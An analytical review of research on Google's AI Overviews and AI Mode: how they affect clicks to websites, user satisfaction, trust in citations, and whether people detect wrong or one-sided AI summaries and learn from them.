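Google's public statements about lost clicks add up to an argument in four steps:

1. Some people want only a quick fact, such as the date of the next full moon, and the Overview gives it to them.
2. The clicks that disappear are therefore mostly brief visits of little value.
3. The clicks that remain are of higher quality, because people who still open a page want to read it.
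4. So people are happier with Search, and websites lose little.

Reid's claim about quick facts, such as the full moon, is plausible. Sports scores and other direct answers on the results page have long had the same effect. But Google hasn't said in how many zero-click searches people find what they need.

Reid calls the brief visits "bounce clicks". In an April 2026 interview, covered in Danny Goodwin's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* (Search Engine Land), she used the term for people who come straight back because they were unhappy with a page. She also described people who open a page, see the fact they wanted and leave. Both kinds of visit last a few seconds, but only the second gives readers what they wanted. Search Engine Journal noted that Reid gave no data with this explanation.

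The claim about higher quality could be true even if websites lose many good visits. Google defines a "quality click" as one where the person doesn't quickly click back. Suppose a gardening site gets 100 clicks, of which 80 are quality clicks. If Overviews take away 15 of the quick returns and 25 of the quality clicks, the site is left with 60 clicks, of which 55 are quality clicks. The share of quality clicks has risen from 80% to about 92%, but the site has lost 25 readers who would have stayed.

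Reid also makes the stronger claim that Google was sending slightly more quality clicks in total than a year earlier. She gives no figures, and like Google's other totals, this one could rise simply because people search more.

### Were the lost clicks worth less?

In the June 2026 revision of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen tested this directly. For searches where Google returned an Overview, they compared what people did after clicking through to a website when the extension hid the Overview and when it didn't. If Overviews mainly remove poor visits, the group without them should have more poor visits among its clicks.

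According to Search Engine Journal, people in both groups returned to the results page after about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab. About 18% of visits in each group ended within ten seconds without further interaction, and time on the website did not differ significantly between the groups.

Combining the 18% with the click rates gives a rough idea of what websites lose for every hundred searches that return an Overview:

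| | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended within ten seconds | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Other visits | 30 | 51 | 21 |
| All outbound clicks | 37 | 62 | 25 |

If all 25 lost clicks had been visits of under ten seconds, such visits would have made up about 51% of clicks in the group without Overviews. If half of them had been, the share would have been about 31%. With thousands of clicks in each group, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed either difference. They could have missed a difference of a point or two, so the lost clicks may have been slightly more likely than the rest to be that short, but most of them were longer visits.

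Google might still be measuring something else. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told the podcast host Seufert that the researchers couldn't see whether people went on to buy anything, and that Google may have larger samples or look at particular groups of users. PPC Land reports that time on a page is also an error-prone measure. But Sen added that any explanation would have to account for why the researchers found no difference in the behaviour they could measure.

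One possible explanation is that Google is comparing different kinds of searches. Google (2025) told website owners that clicks from results pages with Overviews "are higher quality", with visitors more likely to spend longer on the site. Someone who opens an article about crabgrass may well stay longer than someone who opens a shop's page to check its hours, with or without an Overview. Google's statement could therefore be accurate even if Overviews didn't cause the difference.

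Google is more careful in its current guide for site owners, which describes a chance to reach people who "may be more inclined to engage with your site".

The referral data that the CMA requires Google to supply should help publishers judge the quality of visits from AI features, but it can't show how long people who didn't click would have stayed.

### Did anyone miss the Overviews?

Google has claimed since May 2024 that Overviews make people more satisfied with their search results, but has not published the figures. At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their overall satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it, each on a five-point scale. The averages in their April draft were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0, the same to one decimal place whether or not people had seen Overviews.

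More than 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure, which makes the comparison fairer because people who don't know that anything is missing can't adjust their answers to suit the researchers. It also shows that few people relied on Overviews enough to notice their absence.

But it limits what the ratings can show about the value of each answer. People were rating Google as a whole, which most of them had presumably used for years, and the extension had changed only about four in ten of their searches. If an Overview made a search 0.2 points better, the average over all searches would rise by only 0.08. Agarwal told Seufert that people may not remember a slight gain in convenience two weeks later.

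The survey could detect a large change. Overall satisfaction was more than a point lower among people whom the extension sent to AI Mode, though they almost certainly noticed the difference. The result for Overviews is therefore good evidence against a large improvement in how people feel about Google, but only weak evidence against a small one.

Agarwal's explanation is that people use whatever is at the top of the page. They read an Overview and stop if there is one, but are just as happy to open a link if there isn't.

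Reid told her interviewers that Google also measures success by whether people come back to Search more often, which she considers a high bar. The experiment can't show whether Overviews have that effect. People without Overviews made about five fewer searches over the two weeks than the other group, which averaged 98, but the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more. Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit, particularly for people who don't know that anything has changed.

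### Time saved

An Overview could save people time without changing how they rate Google. If one gardener reads a summary in 20 seconds and another spends two minutes on a website, both may give Google four out of five.

Overviews may have saved people a little time during the experiment. When the extension hid them, people each made about eight more website visits over two weeks on searches that returned an Overview. If each visit took two minutes, that would be 16 minutes, less the time they would have spent reading the Overviews. Few people would notice the difference, but across a billion users it would add up to a lot of time.

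To measure properly whether AI Overviews save people time, researchers would need to time the whole task, from the first search until the person has what they need, including any visits to websites. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the plan Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered for their experiment, lists time spent on the results page among its measures. That measure alone could be misleading, because someone who reads an Overview may stay on the results page longer and still finish sooner.

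The test would also have to check the answers. The gardener who sowed the seed may have been the quickest of the three.

### How Microsoft scores a search without a click

Search companies test changes by showing them to some users and not others, and they need a way to tell which version worked better. Clicks used to be a convenient measure. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that Microsoft uses, called Session Success Rate.

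The method starts with trained judges, who review complete search sessions. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The judges see the queries, the clicks, the time spent on each page and a video recording of the session, and decide whether each search succeeded. Every search and every session receives at least two judgements.

The judges' decisions on 6,904 searches show how poor a guide clicks are:

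| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Searches without a click | 53.2% | 46.8% |

By this count, slightly more than half of the searches without a click were good abandonments. Microsoft deliberately included extra mobile sessions and sessions with several queries, which are harder to interpret, so the figure isn't an estimate for all searches. It also doesn't directly measure searches on Google. But it is a reason not to treat zero-click searches as all successes or all failures.

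Judges can't watch every search, so the researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from ordinary usage records instead of the video. For a search with no click, the model checks whether the person spent a meaningful amount of time on the results page, didn't scroll down at once or scan far down the page, and didn't rephrase the query in a way that suggests a struggle. No single sign is enough. A long stay, for example, may mean that the person was reading an answer or still looking for one.

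A session's score is the average of its searches' scores. If the first two searches fail and the third succeeds, the session scores one third. Hwang and colleagues also tried counting a session as a success if any search succeeded, or if the last one did, but the average matched the judges' ratings best.

They tested the model on sessions it hadn't been trained on, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures correctly identified. Calling every search a success would score 0.50, as would guessing at random, on average. Their model scored 0.75 for all searches and 0.68 for those without a click, where an earlier rule scored 0.45.

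A model with a score of 0.68 still makes many mistakes. If it errs equally often on successes and failures, it will label about 51 of every 100 searches without a click as good abandonments, but about 15 of those will be failures. These errors matter less when a company compares two large groups of users, provided the model makes them equally often in both.

Hwang and colleagues therefore also checked the score against 12 past experiments that had changed how often people came back to search, the same kind of signal that Reid described. The score moved in the same direction as the return rate in seven experiments, showed no clear change in four and moved in the opposite direction in one. The match was best for changes to the ranking or presentation of results, where the two moved together in six of seven experiments.

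In one Microsoft ranking experiment, clicks rose while predicted good abandonment (searches that satisfy the user without a click) fell. A team that looked only at clicks would have seen a clear improvement. Because Microsoft had both figures, it investigated further instead of releasing the change.

Across about 4,000 other experiments, the new score showed a statistically significant change about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. This sensitivity makes the score useful for quick decisions, but it doesn't show that the changes the score detects are real gains for users.

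The method may also be hard to use for testing whether Overviews help. Removing an Overview changes what is on the screen and how far people scroll, whether or not they find what they need. Microsoft doesn't use the score when a change to the page affects whether it can collect the model's input data.

### Predicting satisfaction with an AI summary

A second team, from Renmin University of China and the Chinese search company Baidu, tried to predict how satisfied people were with the AI summary itself (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*). They had 31 people do search tasks in a lab and rate the summary after each of 554 queries. They also obtained 6,589 searches from an unnamed company's search engine, where a pop-up asked users to rate the summary from one to five.

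The system gives a language model the query, the summary and a list of what the person did, such as how long they viewed the summary, which results they opened and what they searched for next. The model first interprets each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neither, and then predicts the rating.

Familiar signals need interpretation when a search shows an AI summary, because they become ambiguous. A long visit to a web page normally suggests that the search went well, but after an AI summary it may mean that the summary left something out or made the person curious.

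In one case, a person searched for "conference poster layout", viewed the summary for 43 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. The person had apparently adopted the layout that the summary recommended and moved on to the next problem, although the new search looks like a sign of failure. In the questionnaire, they complained that the summary was too long but did not say that it gave the wrong answer.

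The predictions were better than those of the other methods the team tried, but still rough. On the company's data, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.46, and the average error was 1.1 points on the five-point scale. The ratings may also be unrepresentative, since they come only from people who answered a pop-up.

### Why satisfaction can't stand in for accuracy

Wang and colleagues also compared people's ratings with automatic scores of summary quality. Four faithfulness scores, meant to measure whether a text sticks to its sources, had correlations with satisfaction of only 0.03 to 0.08 on the company's data. Scores for relevance to the question had higher correlations, from 0.23 to 0.32. People seem to have responded more to whether a summary addressed their question than to whether its sources supported it.

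This is only indirect evidence about accuracy. One automatic correctness score had a correlation of 0.29 with satisfaction on the company's data but only 0.07 in the laboratory. Automatic scores make mistakes, which weakens any correlation, and the researchers had no reference answers to check the summaries against.

The more basic problem is that people rate an answer using what they know at the time. The gardener who believed the wrong answer spent a reasonable time reading, didn't rephrase the question and left. Microsoft's model would probably classify that as a success, and the judges might too, since they infer success from what people do. The gardener would probably also give the Overview a good rating, because the bare patches won't appear until weeks later.

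A correct answer can also disappoint. The gardener who put the seed away may have wanted to hear that it was fine to sow. Someone with liver disease may be more pleased with an Overview that makes their blood test look normal than with one that sends them to a doctor.

This would matter more if companies trained their systems on satisfaction. Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a direct reward when training the models that write AI summaries. Unless the training also checked facts, a false answer that readers believed would be rewarded as highly as a true one, and more highly if it was the answer they had hoped for.

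## How people use AI Mode

A gardener who wants to know more after reading an AI Mode answer about herbicide and grass seed can ask a follow-up question, such as how long the herbicide stays active, and get another AI-written answer in the same conversation. The gardener can also run a new search for a fresh set of results, or read the instructions on a source such as the manufacturer's page.

Asking a follow-up question is less likely to expose a mistake than opening a source. If AI Mode wrongly said that the two products are safe together, a follow-up about how much seed to buy may well get an answer that builds on the error, whereas the manufacturer's page would contradict it. Someone can therefore ask many questions about a subject without seeing anything the model didn't write.

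### Longer queries and more follow-ups

Most of the published figures on AI Mode come from Google. In May 2026, Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* reported that the average AI Mode query was three times as long as a traditional one and that more than one in six used voice, images or other non-text input. It also reported that the number of AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since the U.S. launch a year earlier. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* gave the same threefold figure for query length in October, so the difference has lasted.

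People may take their long questions to AI Mode and keep using ordinary search for short ones, so long queries in AI Mode don't show that it makes people more curious.

Google also reported that follow-up queries in the United States had grown by more than 40% a month on average. This does not necessarily mean that conversations are getting longer, because AI Mode queries as a whole had also "more than doubled" each quarter. Growth of 40% a month is about 2.7-fold a quarter (1.4³), and if all AI Mode queries grew at that rate, follow-ups would be no more common per conversation than before.

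Google said on its Q4 earnings call that daily AI Mode queries per American user had doubled since launch and that "a significant portion" of queries now led to a follow-up, but it didn't say how large a portion. Follow-ups are queries too, so someone who used to ask one question a day and now asks one question and one follow-up has doubled their count without looking up a second topic.

None of these figures cover visits to websites. Google counts any later query in the same thread as a follow-up, whether it's "are you sure about that?" or "make it shorter", so the growth in follow-ups can't show whether people check the answers more or less than they used to.

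### How few searches reach AI Mode

Outside estimates suggest that AI Mode handles a tiny share of Google searches. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) found that 0.34% of American searches led into AI Mode between January and April 2026, using panel data from the analytics company Similarweb. In a separate panel from Datos, the share was less than 0.25% of desktop searches, according to New Zealand's Marketing Association.

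These numbers are fairly consistent with the billion monthly users that Google reported for AI Mode in May. If 0.34% of Google's roughly 420 billion monthly searches led to AI Mode, people would enter it about 1.4 billion times a month, enough for a billion people to use it once or twice each. This is only a rough check because it applies an American rate to the whole world, but it shows that AI Mode could have a huge number of users who hardly ever use it.

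The SparkToro figure may be too low because it leaves out Google's mobile app. It is also getting old. If the share had doubled every quarter since it was measured, it would now be just under 3%.

What counts as using AI Mode is becoming harder to define. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience", and the box under an Overview can take people into AI Mode without their choosing to use it.

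### People who had to use AI Mode

Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide Overviews from one group and send another group of 295 people to AI Mode every time they searched Google. According to PPC Land, the revised paper reports that people who stayed in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outbound clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people who used Google as usual. In the April draft, 70% of AI Mode searches ended without a click, compared with 60% of searches on the usual page.

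People in the AI Mode group were also much less satisfied. On five-point scales where the usual group averaged about 4, the AI Mode group's ratings were lower by 1.14 points for overall satisfaction with Google Search, 1.15 for the quality of the information and 0.87 for the ease of finding it.

Many people in this group dropped out before the two weeks were over. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a second one that forced Google to show plain links, which also counted as dropping out. Far more people dropped out of this group than out of the others, so Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

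The satisfaction ratings for AI Mode are probably too high because they include only people who stayed for the full period, and those who disliked it most had the most reason to leave. If, for example, 60 of every 100 people stayed and rated it 2.9, and the 40 who left would have rated it 2.0, the average for everyone would be about 2.5. Satisfaction would then have fallen by about 1.5 points instead of 1.1.

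The dropouts probably have the opposite effect on the click results. People who restore plain links presumably like opening websites. Without them, the remaining group would click less than the full group, so AI Mode would seem to remove more clicks than it does. The figure of 70% of searches without a click is probably somewhat too high for the same reason. This is less certain, because some people may have left after failing to find anything worth clicking.

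But the researchers' counting method makes the loss of clicks look smaller. They counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, and added up all its clicks, while they counted each query on the ordinary page separately. If the average conversation replaced two ordinary searches, the comparable figure would be 0.18 clicks per search, so Agarwal and Sen consider 0.36 a generous estimate for AI Mode. The two distortions have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

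The counting rule also makes it hard to tell whether the AI Mode group asked fewer questions. It began 12,507 searches, about 42 per person, while people in the other two groups averaged about 91. Some of the difference must come from follow-ups, which didn't count as new searches, and some from people who left early.

The low ratings also need careful interpretation, because participants used AI Mode for every search. About 18% of searches in the experiment were attempts to reach a particular site, and someone who types the name of their bank wants its website rather than a conversation. The ratings are good evidence that AI Mode would be a poor replacement for all of Google Search, but much weaker evidence about people who choose it for a question that suits it.

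People who choose AI Mode might also click less than this group did, because they are less likely to use it just to find a site. TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026* cites an estimate from Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, that 92% to 94% of AI Mode sessions end without a click to an outside website.

### Watching people do set tasks

Three other studies recorded people using AI Mode for assigned tasks. How often people went on to visit a website varied widely between the studies.

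*What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals about the Future* (Indig and Johnson, 2025) describes a study for Growth Memo, a newsletter about search marketing. In August and September 2025, 37 American adults thought aloud while doing seven tasks, such as choosing between an Oura ring and an Apple Watch to track sleep. The median number of external clicks across 250 completed tasks was zero, and in 77.6% of those tasks people never left AI Mode for a website.

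In two of the seven tasks, participants had to put a product in a shop's online basket. Those two tasks produced 75 outbound clicks, about two-thirds of the total, while the tasks that involved comparing two products produced six or fewer each. Eric Van Buskirk, the study's research director, acknowledged that the basket instructions account for most of the outbound clicks. If everyone had followed those instructions, people would have reached a website in at least two of every seven tasks, or about 29%. They did so in only 22%, so some participants either ignored the instruction or made visits that the coders missed.

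For Citation Labs' *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*, Van Buskirk's team watched 48 people do 185 shopping tasks, 149 in AI Mode and 36 in ordinary search. Participants shortlisted televisions, laptops, washers and dryers, or car insurance, usually for a hypothetical friend or a small business. In 64% of the AI Mode tasks, they clicked nothing, not even a product card within the page, and in 23% they visited an outside website.

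The study's headline claim is that 74% of AI Mode shortlists came straight from the answer, with no outside check, but its tables give other figures. One gives 88%, for laptops and insurance only. Another gives 69% and is labeled AI Mode, although its total of 181 tasks shows that it must include ordinary searches. The underlying counts for AI Mode are 117 of 147 tasks, or 80%. All of these figures support much the same conclusion, but 74% is not a precise result.

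For laptops and insurance, which people researched with both AI Mode and ordinary search, the figures imply that about 77% of AI Mode tasks involved no click, compared with 11% of ordinary searches. In more than half of the ordinary searches, people ended up with a shortlist they had put together themselves from several sources. The samples are small, though, and people did the ordinary searches after two tasks in AI Mode, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

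By contrast, people in Olivo's local-services study, *Google AI Mode Sends Traffic in 69% of Transactional Queries*, reached a website in 69% of sessions. In the study, 52 people in the United States and Canada carried out 141 searches for a dentist, a place to get Botox or a dermatologist to look at a worrying mole. Only 27% felt ready to decide from AI Mode alone, and people looked at an average of 3.7 results.

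| | Tasks | AI Mode tasks observed | Reached a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indig and Johnson | Comparisons, opinions and two purchases | 250 | 22% |
| Citation Labs | Shortlist a major purchase or insurance | 149 | 23% |
| Olivo | Choose a local health or cosmetic provider | 141 | 69% |

### Why the task matters so much

The gap between 23% and 69% is far too large to be chance, and differences between the tasks probably explain most of it. Someone choosing a dentist needs to know about appointments, prices and staff, and the practice's own site is the obvious place to look. If the task is to name two televisions for a friend, a person can finish as soon as the answer names two.

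The studies also gave participants different instructions. Olivo told people to act as if they needed the service themselves, and let them switch to ordinary Google or Instagram. The shopping study asked for a shortlist rather than a final decision, so its participants may have stopped before making the checks a real buyer would make.

Even within the shopping study, the share of AI Mode tasks without a click ranged from 47% for washers and dryers to 85% for insurance. Washers have to fit a space and a budget, and people could open a card to see the price at a particular shop. For insurance, they mostly got text with typical rates. A click would have been especially useful there, because in 10 of the 16 insurance tasks where the coders could judge how well people understood the price, people accepted figures without checking whether they applied to their friend's state or driving record.

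The type of task also seems to affect how people write their queries. In the shopping study, 83% of AI Mode tasks used full sentences, whereas Olivo found that most people looking for local services did not. Google's average of triple-length queries must therefore include many short ones, such as "dentist near me".

All of these studies come from businesses that stand to gain from the results they found. Citation Labs, which also sponsored the Growth Memo study, helps companies get their brands into AI answers, and its report advises them to do that. Olivo's agency, Sagapixel, sells search marketing, and he concludes that business websites "remain vital". This doesn't make the recordings false, and Olivo has published his raw data. But a sponsor that chooses the tasks can strongly influence the resulting percentage, even if everyone codes the videos honestly.

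### Further in, or finished sooner?

Many people send AI Mode only one prompt. In the local-services study, 61% of searches used a single prompt. In the shopping study, about 55% of AI Mode tasks had no follow-up, and the average was just under one follow-up per task.

In 42% of the tasks with follow-ups, shoppers narrowed the options by price or specification. In 35% they asked AI Mode to explain a recommendation, and in 26% they moved to another kind of product or seller. In 30% they asked AI Mode to choose for them, which counts as a follow-up by Google's definition even though it is meant to end the search.

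Shoppers don't seem to use follow-up questions simply as a substitute for opening websites. Those who checked AI Mode's suggestions on an outside site asked an average of 1.3 follow-ups per task, compared with 0.9 for those who accepted the list without an outside check. The first group included only 15 tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the most likely reason is that careful shoppers both ask more questions and check more sites.

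New searches are harder to study. SparkToro reports that the share of Google searches followed by another search rose by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. It takes this as a sign that Google has succeeded in getting people to search more, but people also search again when their first attempt fails. The 2024 and 2026 figures also came from different panels, and almost none of the searches involved AI Mode.

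There seems to be no academic study based on logs of ordinary AI Mode conversations. The closest is *The New Shape of Search* (2026), by Iannelli and Ai, who work at the company Scrunch AI. They linked people's use of standalone chatbots, mainly ChatGPT and Gemini, to their web browsing in February 2026. They left out AI Mode because their data couldn't cleanly separate AI Mode from the Google results page.

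About 34% of sessions with a chatbot included no search or visit to any other website, compared with 20% of sessions built around ordinary search. Iannelli and Ai warn against counting such sessions as successes. People choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot, so differences in the tasks may explain the gap, as they probably do in the studies of AI Mode.

In the same study, people usually opened web pages after an ordinary search, but with chatbots they more often browsed the web beforehand. In 18% of chatbot sessions, people had visited other sites or searched only before using the chatbot, and in 10.5% only afterwards.

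According to Google's May report, shoppers often begin with traditional search and then click into AI Mode to go deeper. Some people who don't click a link in AI Mode may therefore have already read relevant pages. A count that starts when AI Mode opens would miss those pages, and would record someone who had just read a manufacturer's site as never having looked at a source.

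## Whether readers check, believe and learn from the answers

A click on a cited source shows that the page opened, but not whether the reader checked the answer, changed their mind or learned anything. Suppose a gardener reads the false claim in an AI Overview that it is safe to sow grass seed in the same week as applying a pre-emergent herbicide, then clicks the link to the manufacturer's instructions. The gardener might look for the waiting period and compare it with the Overview, or might just check the price. A gardener who compares them may still believe the Overview. One who does correct the belief may not understand why the herbicide stops seed from sprouting, and could make the same mistake with another product.

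Researchers have mostly studied separately whether readers open a source, compare it with the claim, change a belief or learn the subject. Click data measure only the first of these. In the Pew panel, Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview, so they rarely check Overviews through the links. They may check in other ways, such as reading the ranked results underneath or noticing a claim they already know to be false.

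### How often people look at the sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students received no instructions about the references. The rates at which they hovered over and clicked references were highest on ChatGPT, at only about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 and stayed high even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

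The other systems were Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini (Google's chatbot), Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral and Perplexity, in versions from July 2025. The study did not include AI Overviews or AI Mode and had only 12 students, so its percentages can't be applied to Google Search. The general pattern probably does apply, because these students had been asked to assess accuracy, which gave them a reason to check that most searchers lack. But they may have felt able to judge the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, without help.

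A larger experiment found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice, and showed some of them answers with numbered citations. Participants hovered over a citation in just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). About four in ten of the people who saw citations hovered over at least one. Hovering revealed only the web address, which can show that a source is a university or a shop but not whether it supports the answer.

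*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study of Google by Rolon-Merette and colleagues, in which Overviews drew more visual attention than standard results and people found them useful. The study found no change in click rates. The browser-extension experiment found a drop, and it is better evidence on this point because it followed people's own searches.

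### Citations and trust

Ding and colleagues tested whether citations make people trust an answer more, even if nobody opens them. After ChatGPT wrote an answer, they sent the text to Google and attached the top results as citations, much as Google describes its own corroboration step. Other participants saw random links taken from earlier people's questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

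The average rating was 7.7 for answers without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so a single link seems to have accounted for most of the increase. The analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

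Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have made them more doubtful, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The second explanation fits the data somewhat better. If checking had taught people to distrust the system, those who hovered over a random citation should have trusted the next few answers less, but they did not.

In spring 2024, for *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers that the trial version of Google's AI Overviews had given to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Everyone saw the same wording, but some people also saw links, coloured marks or other additions. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score on a seven-point scale.

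Links raised trust by only 0.09 points. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no measurable difference. People could only find the problem by opening that link, and few probably did. People who saw links made about one more click for every three answers than people who saw none, and that count includes clicks on the rating scales.

Li and Aral also found no sign that people noticed a bad link even in the first answer they saw, when they were clicking most and taking the most time. A link therefore seems to add a little credibility before anyone opens it, whether or not the page supports the answer. Links in an Overview probably add as much credibility to unsupported claims as to supported ones.

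### Who trusts AI search answers

Li and Aral's sample also gives an early picture of trust across the American public. About two-thirds of participants had used an AI search engine by spring 2024. People with a college degree trusted the AI answers more than people without one, and frequent users trusted them more than people who rarely or never used such tools. Links affected trust more among people without a degree.

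The researchers matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, but had trouble finding enough older people. Only 9% of participants were 65 or over, compared with 22% of American adults.

Some participants saw the same text formatted as a featured snippet, with a note that AI had not created it. Li and Aral report that people trusted this version more than the one labelled as AI, but the gap was 0.04 points on the seven-point scale and disappeared in a stricter statistical test. The label had a clearer effect on sharing. People were slightly less willing to share the answer with a friend if they believed AI had written it.

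### When the overview is wrong

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave people false answers in *Can You Tell Me?* to test whether they would spot the mistakes, which trust ratings can't show. They asked 261 people to search for the answer to one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction (a stretching treatment) helps lower back pain. The correct answers, taken from systematic reviews of the medical evidence, were no, yes and no.

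One group saw ten ordinary links. A second saw the same kind of page with an AI overview on top, and a third saw the same overview next to a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources. A Gemini model wrote the overview from search snippets and was instructed to give the wrong answer when someone asked the medical question directly.

| | Links only | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and coach |
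|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Opened at least one result | 85% | 64% | 42% |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

A wrong overview reduced the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points. People who saw it were no less confident than those who saw only links, which suggests that many didn't realise anything was wrong.

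The effect seems to have depended heavily on the question. Across all three groups, 89% of the 85 people who answered the melatonin question got it right, although roughly two-thirds of them had a page with the false overview. If the questions were evenly spread across the groups, the share of correct answers to the other two questions fell from about half with links alone to about a quarter or less with a wrong overview.

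One likely reason is that the rest of the page contradicted the overview on melatonin but not on the other treatments. Result snippets that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered only "no", and people overwhelmingly clicked the positive ones. A false claim that a treatment works would have matched many of the links below it, while a false claim that melatonin doesn't work would have stood out, as Google's denial of Hulk Hogan's death did above a headline reporting it. Many participants may also have already heard that melatonin helps with jet lag.

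People who opened at least one result answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. This doesn't prove that reading the pages helped, because the group shown only links opened more pages and had no false overview to mislead them.

No group saw a correct overview, so the experiment measured only the harm from wrong overviews. If one overview in ten is wrong and each wrong one lowers the share of correct answers by 23 percentage points, the other nine would each have to raise it by only about 2.5 points to offset the loss. Overviews could therefore leave people better informed on average, though someone who relied on a wrong answer about a drug could still be harmed.

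### How a one-sided summary changes opinions

An answer can also mislead by leaving out one side of an argument. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* with 2,004 American adults and four disputed subjects: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each person saw a mock results page with four entries describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones. A language model summarised the page in about 100 words, mentioning only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top of the page, in the middle or not at all.

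The summaries added no facts that weren't already on the page, but they still changed people's views. The table compares each type of summary with no summary, using six-point scales on which a positive number means a more favourable view:

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the subject | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use or consume it | +0.15 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
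| Views on policy | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.34 |

Attitudes changed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person who read about the benefits had a more favourable view than roughly 60% of those who saw no summary. On average, two people who saw the same 12 results but opposite summaries would differ by almost 0.8 points.

Moving the summary from the top of the page to the middle weakened its effect on attitudes but did not remove it. Based on the reported averages, a summary of harms lowered attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. For a summary of benefits, the effects were about 0.45 and 0.30 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Position made no clear difference to people's intentions or policy views.

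People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade of the benefits. Each extra point of trust, on a six-point scale, increased the effect on attitudes by 0.25 points. Trust made no clear difference to how summaries of harms affected attitudes, but it strengthened their effect on intentions and policy views. The researchers seem to have asked about trust only after people had seen the page, so a convincing summary might have raised some people's trust in AI. People who knew less about the subject were also easier to persuade of the benefits.

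The experiment tested deliberately one-sided summaries, and Google's answers may often be more balanced. Participants also couldn't open the results. They gave their opinions immediately, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. But a summary that sounds balanced can also mislead. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised arguments as balanced.

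### What people learn

Someone can get a correct answer from an Overview without learning much about the subject. That hardly matters to someone checking a shop's opening hours, but it does to a gardener who wants to look after a lawn for years.

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either an AI-written answer or ordinary web links and then wrote advice on it. They concluded that those who used AI developed shallower knowledge. The result held even when the AI answer came with live web links, which makes it more relevant to Overviews than a test of a chatbot without sources would be.

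In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice from AI users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Melumad and Yun favour the explanation that people learn by finding and combining sources themselves, and that a ready-made summary does this for them.

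Advice is an indirect measure of knowledge, because people may know more than they write down. Participants also received the same payment however good their advice was, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. A gardener with a dying lawn has more reason to keep reading. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what people do when they have little at stake, but weaker evidence for Melumad's conclusion, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, that AI summaries were less educational "in virtually all the ways that matter".

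Other studies found that summaries helped people learn. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on visual attention, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which students who watched a video with an AI-generated summary or mind map did better on an immediate test than students who had only the video. Bink and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which people who used AI with ordinary search learned more in the short term, although they opened fewer results.

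These findings may not conflict with Melumad and Yun's. In the video experiment, people had the summary in addition to the material, while in theirs the AI answer largely replaced the search for sources. An immediate test may also reward people for remembering a list of facts, whereas giving good advice requires them to know how the facts fit together. An Overview adds to the sources when someone reads it and then opens two or three pages, but most people stop at the Overview, so for them it replaces the sources.

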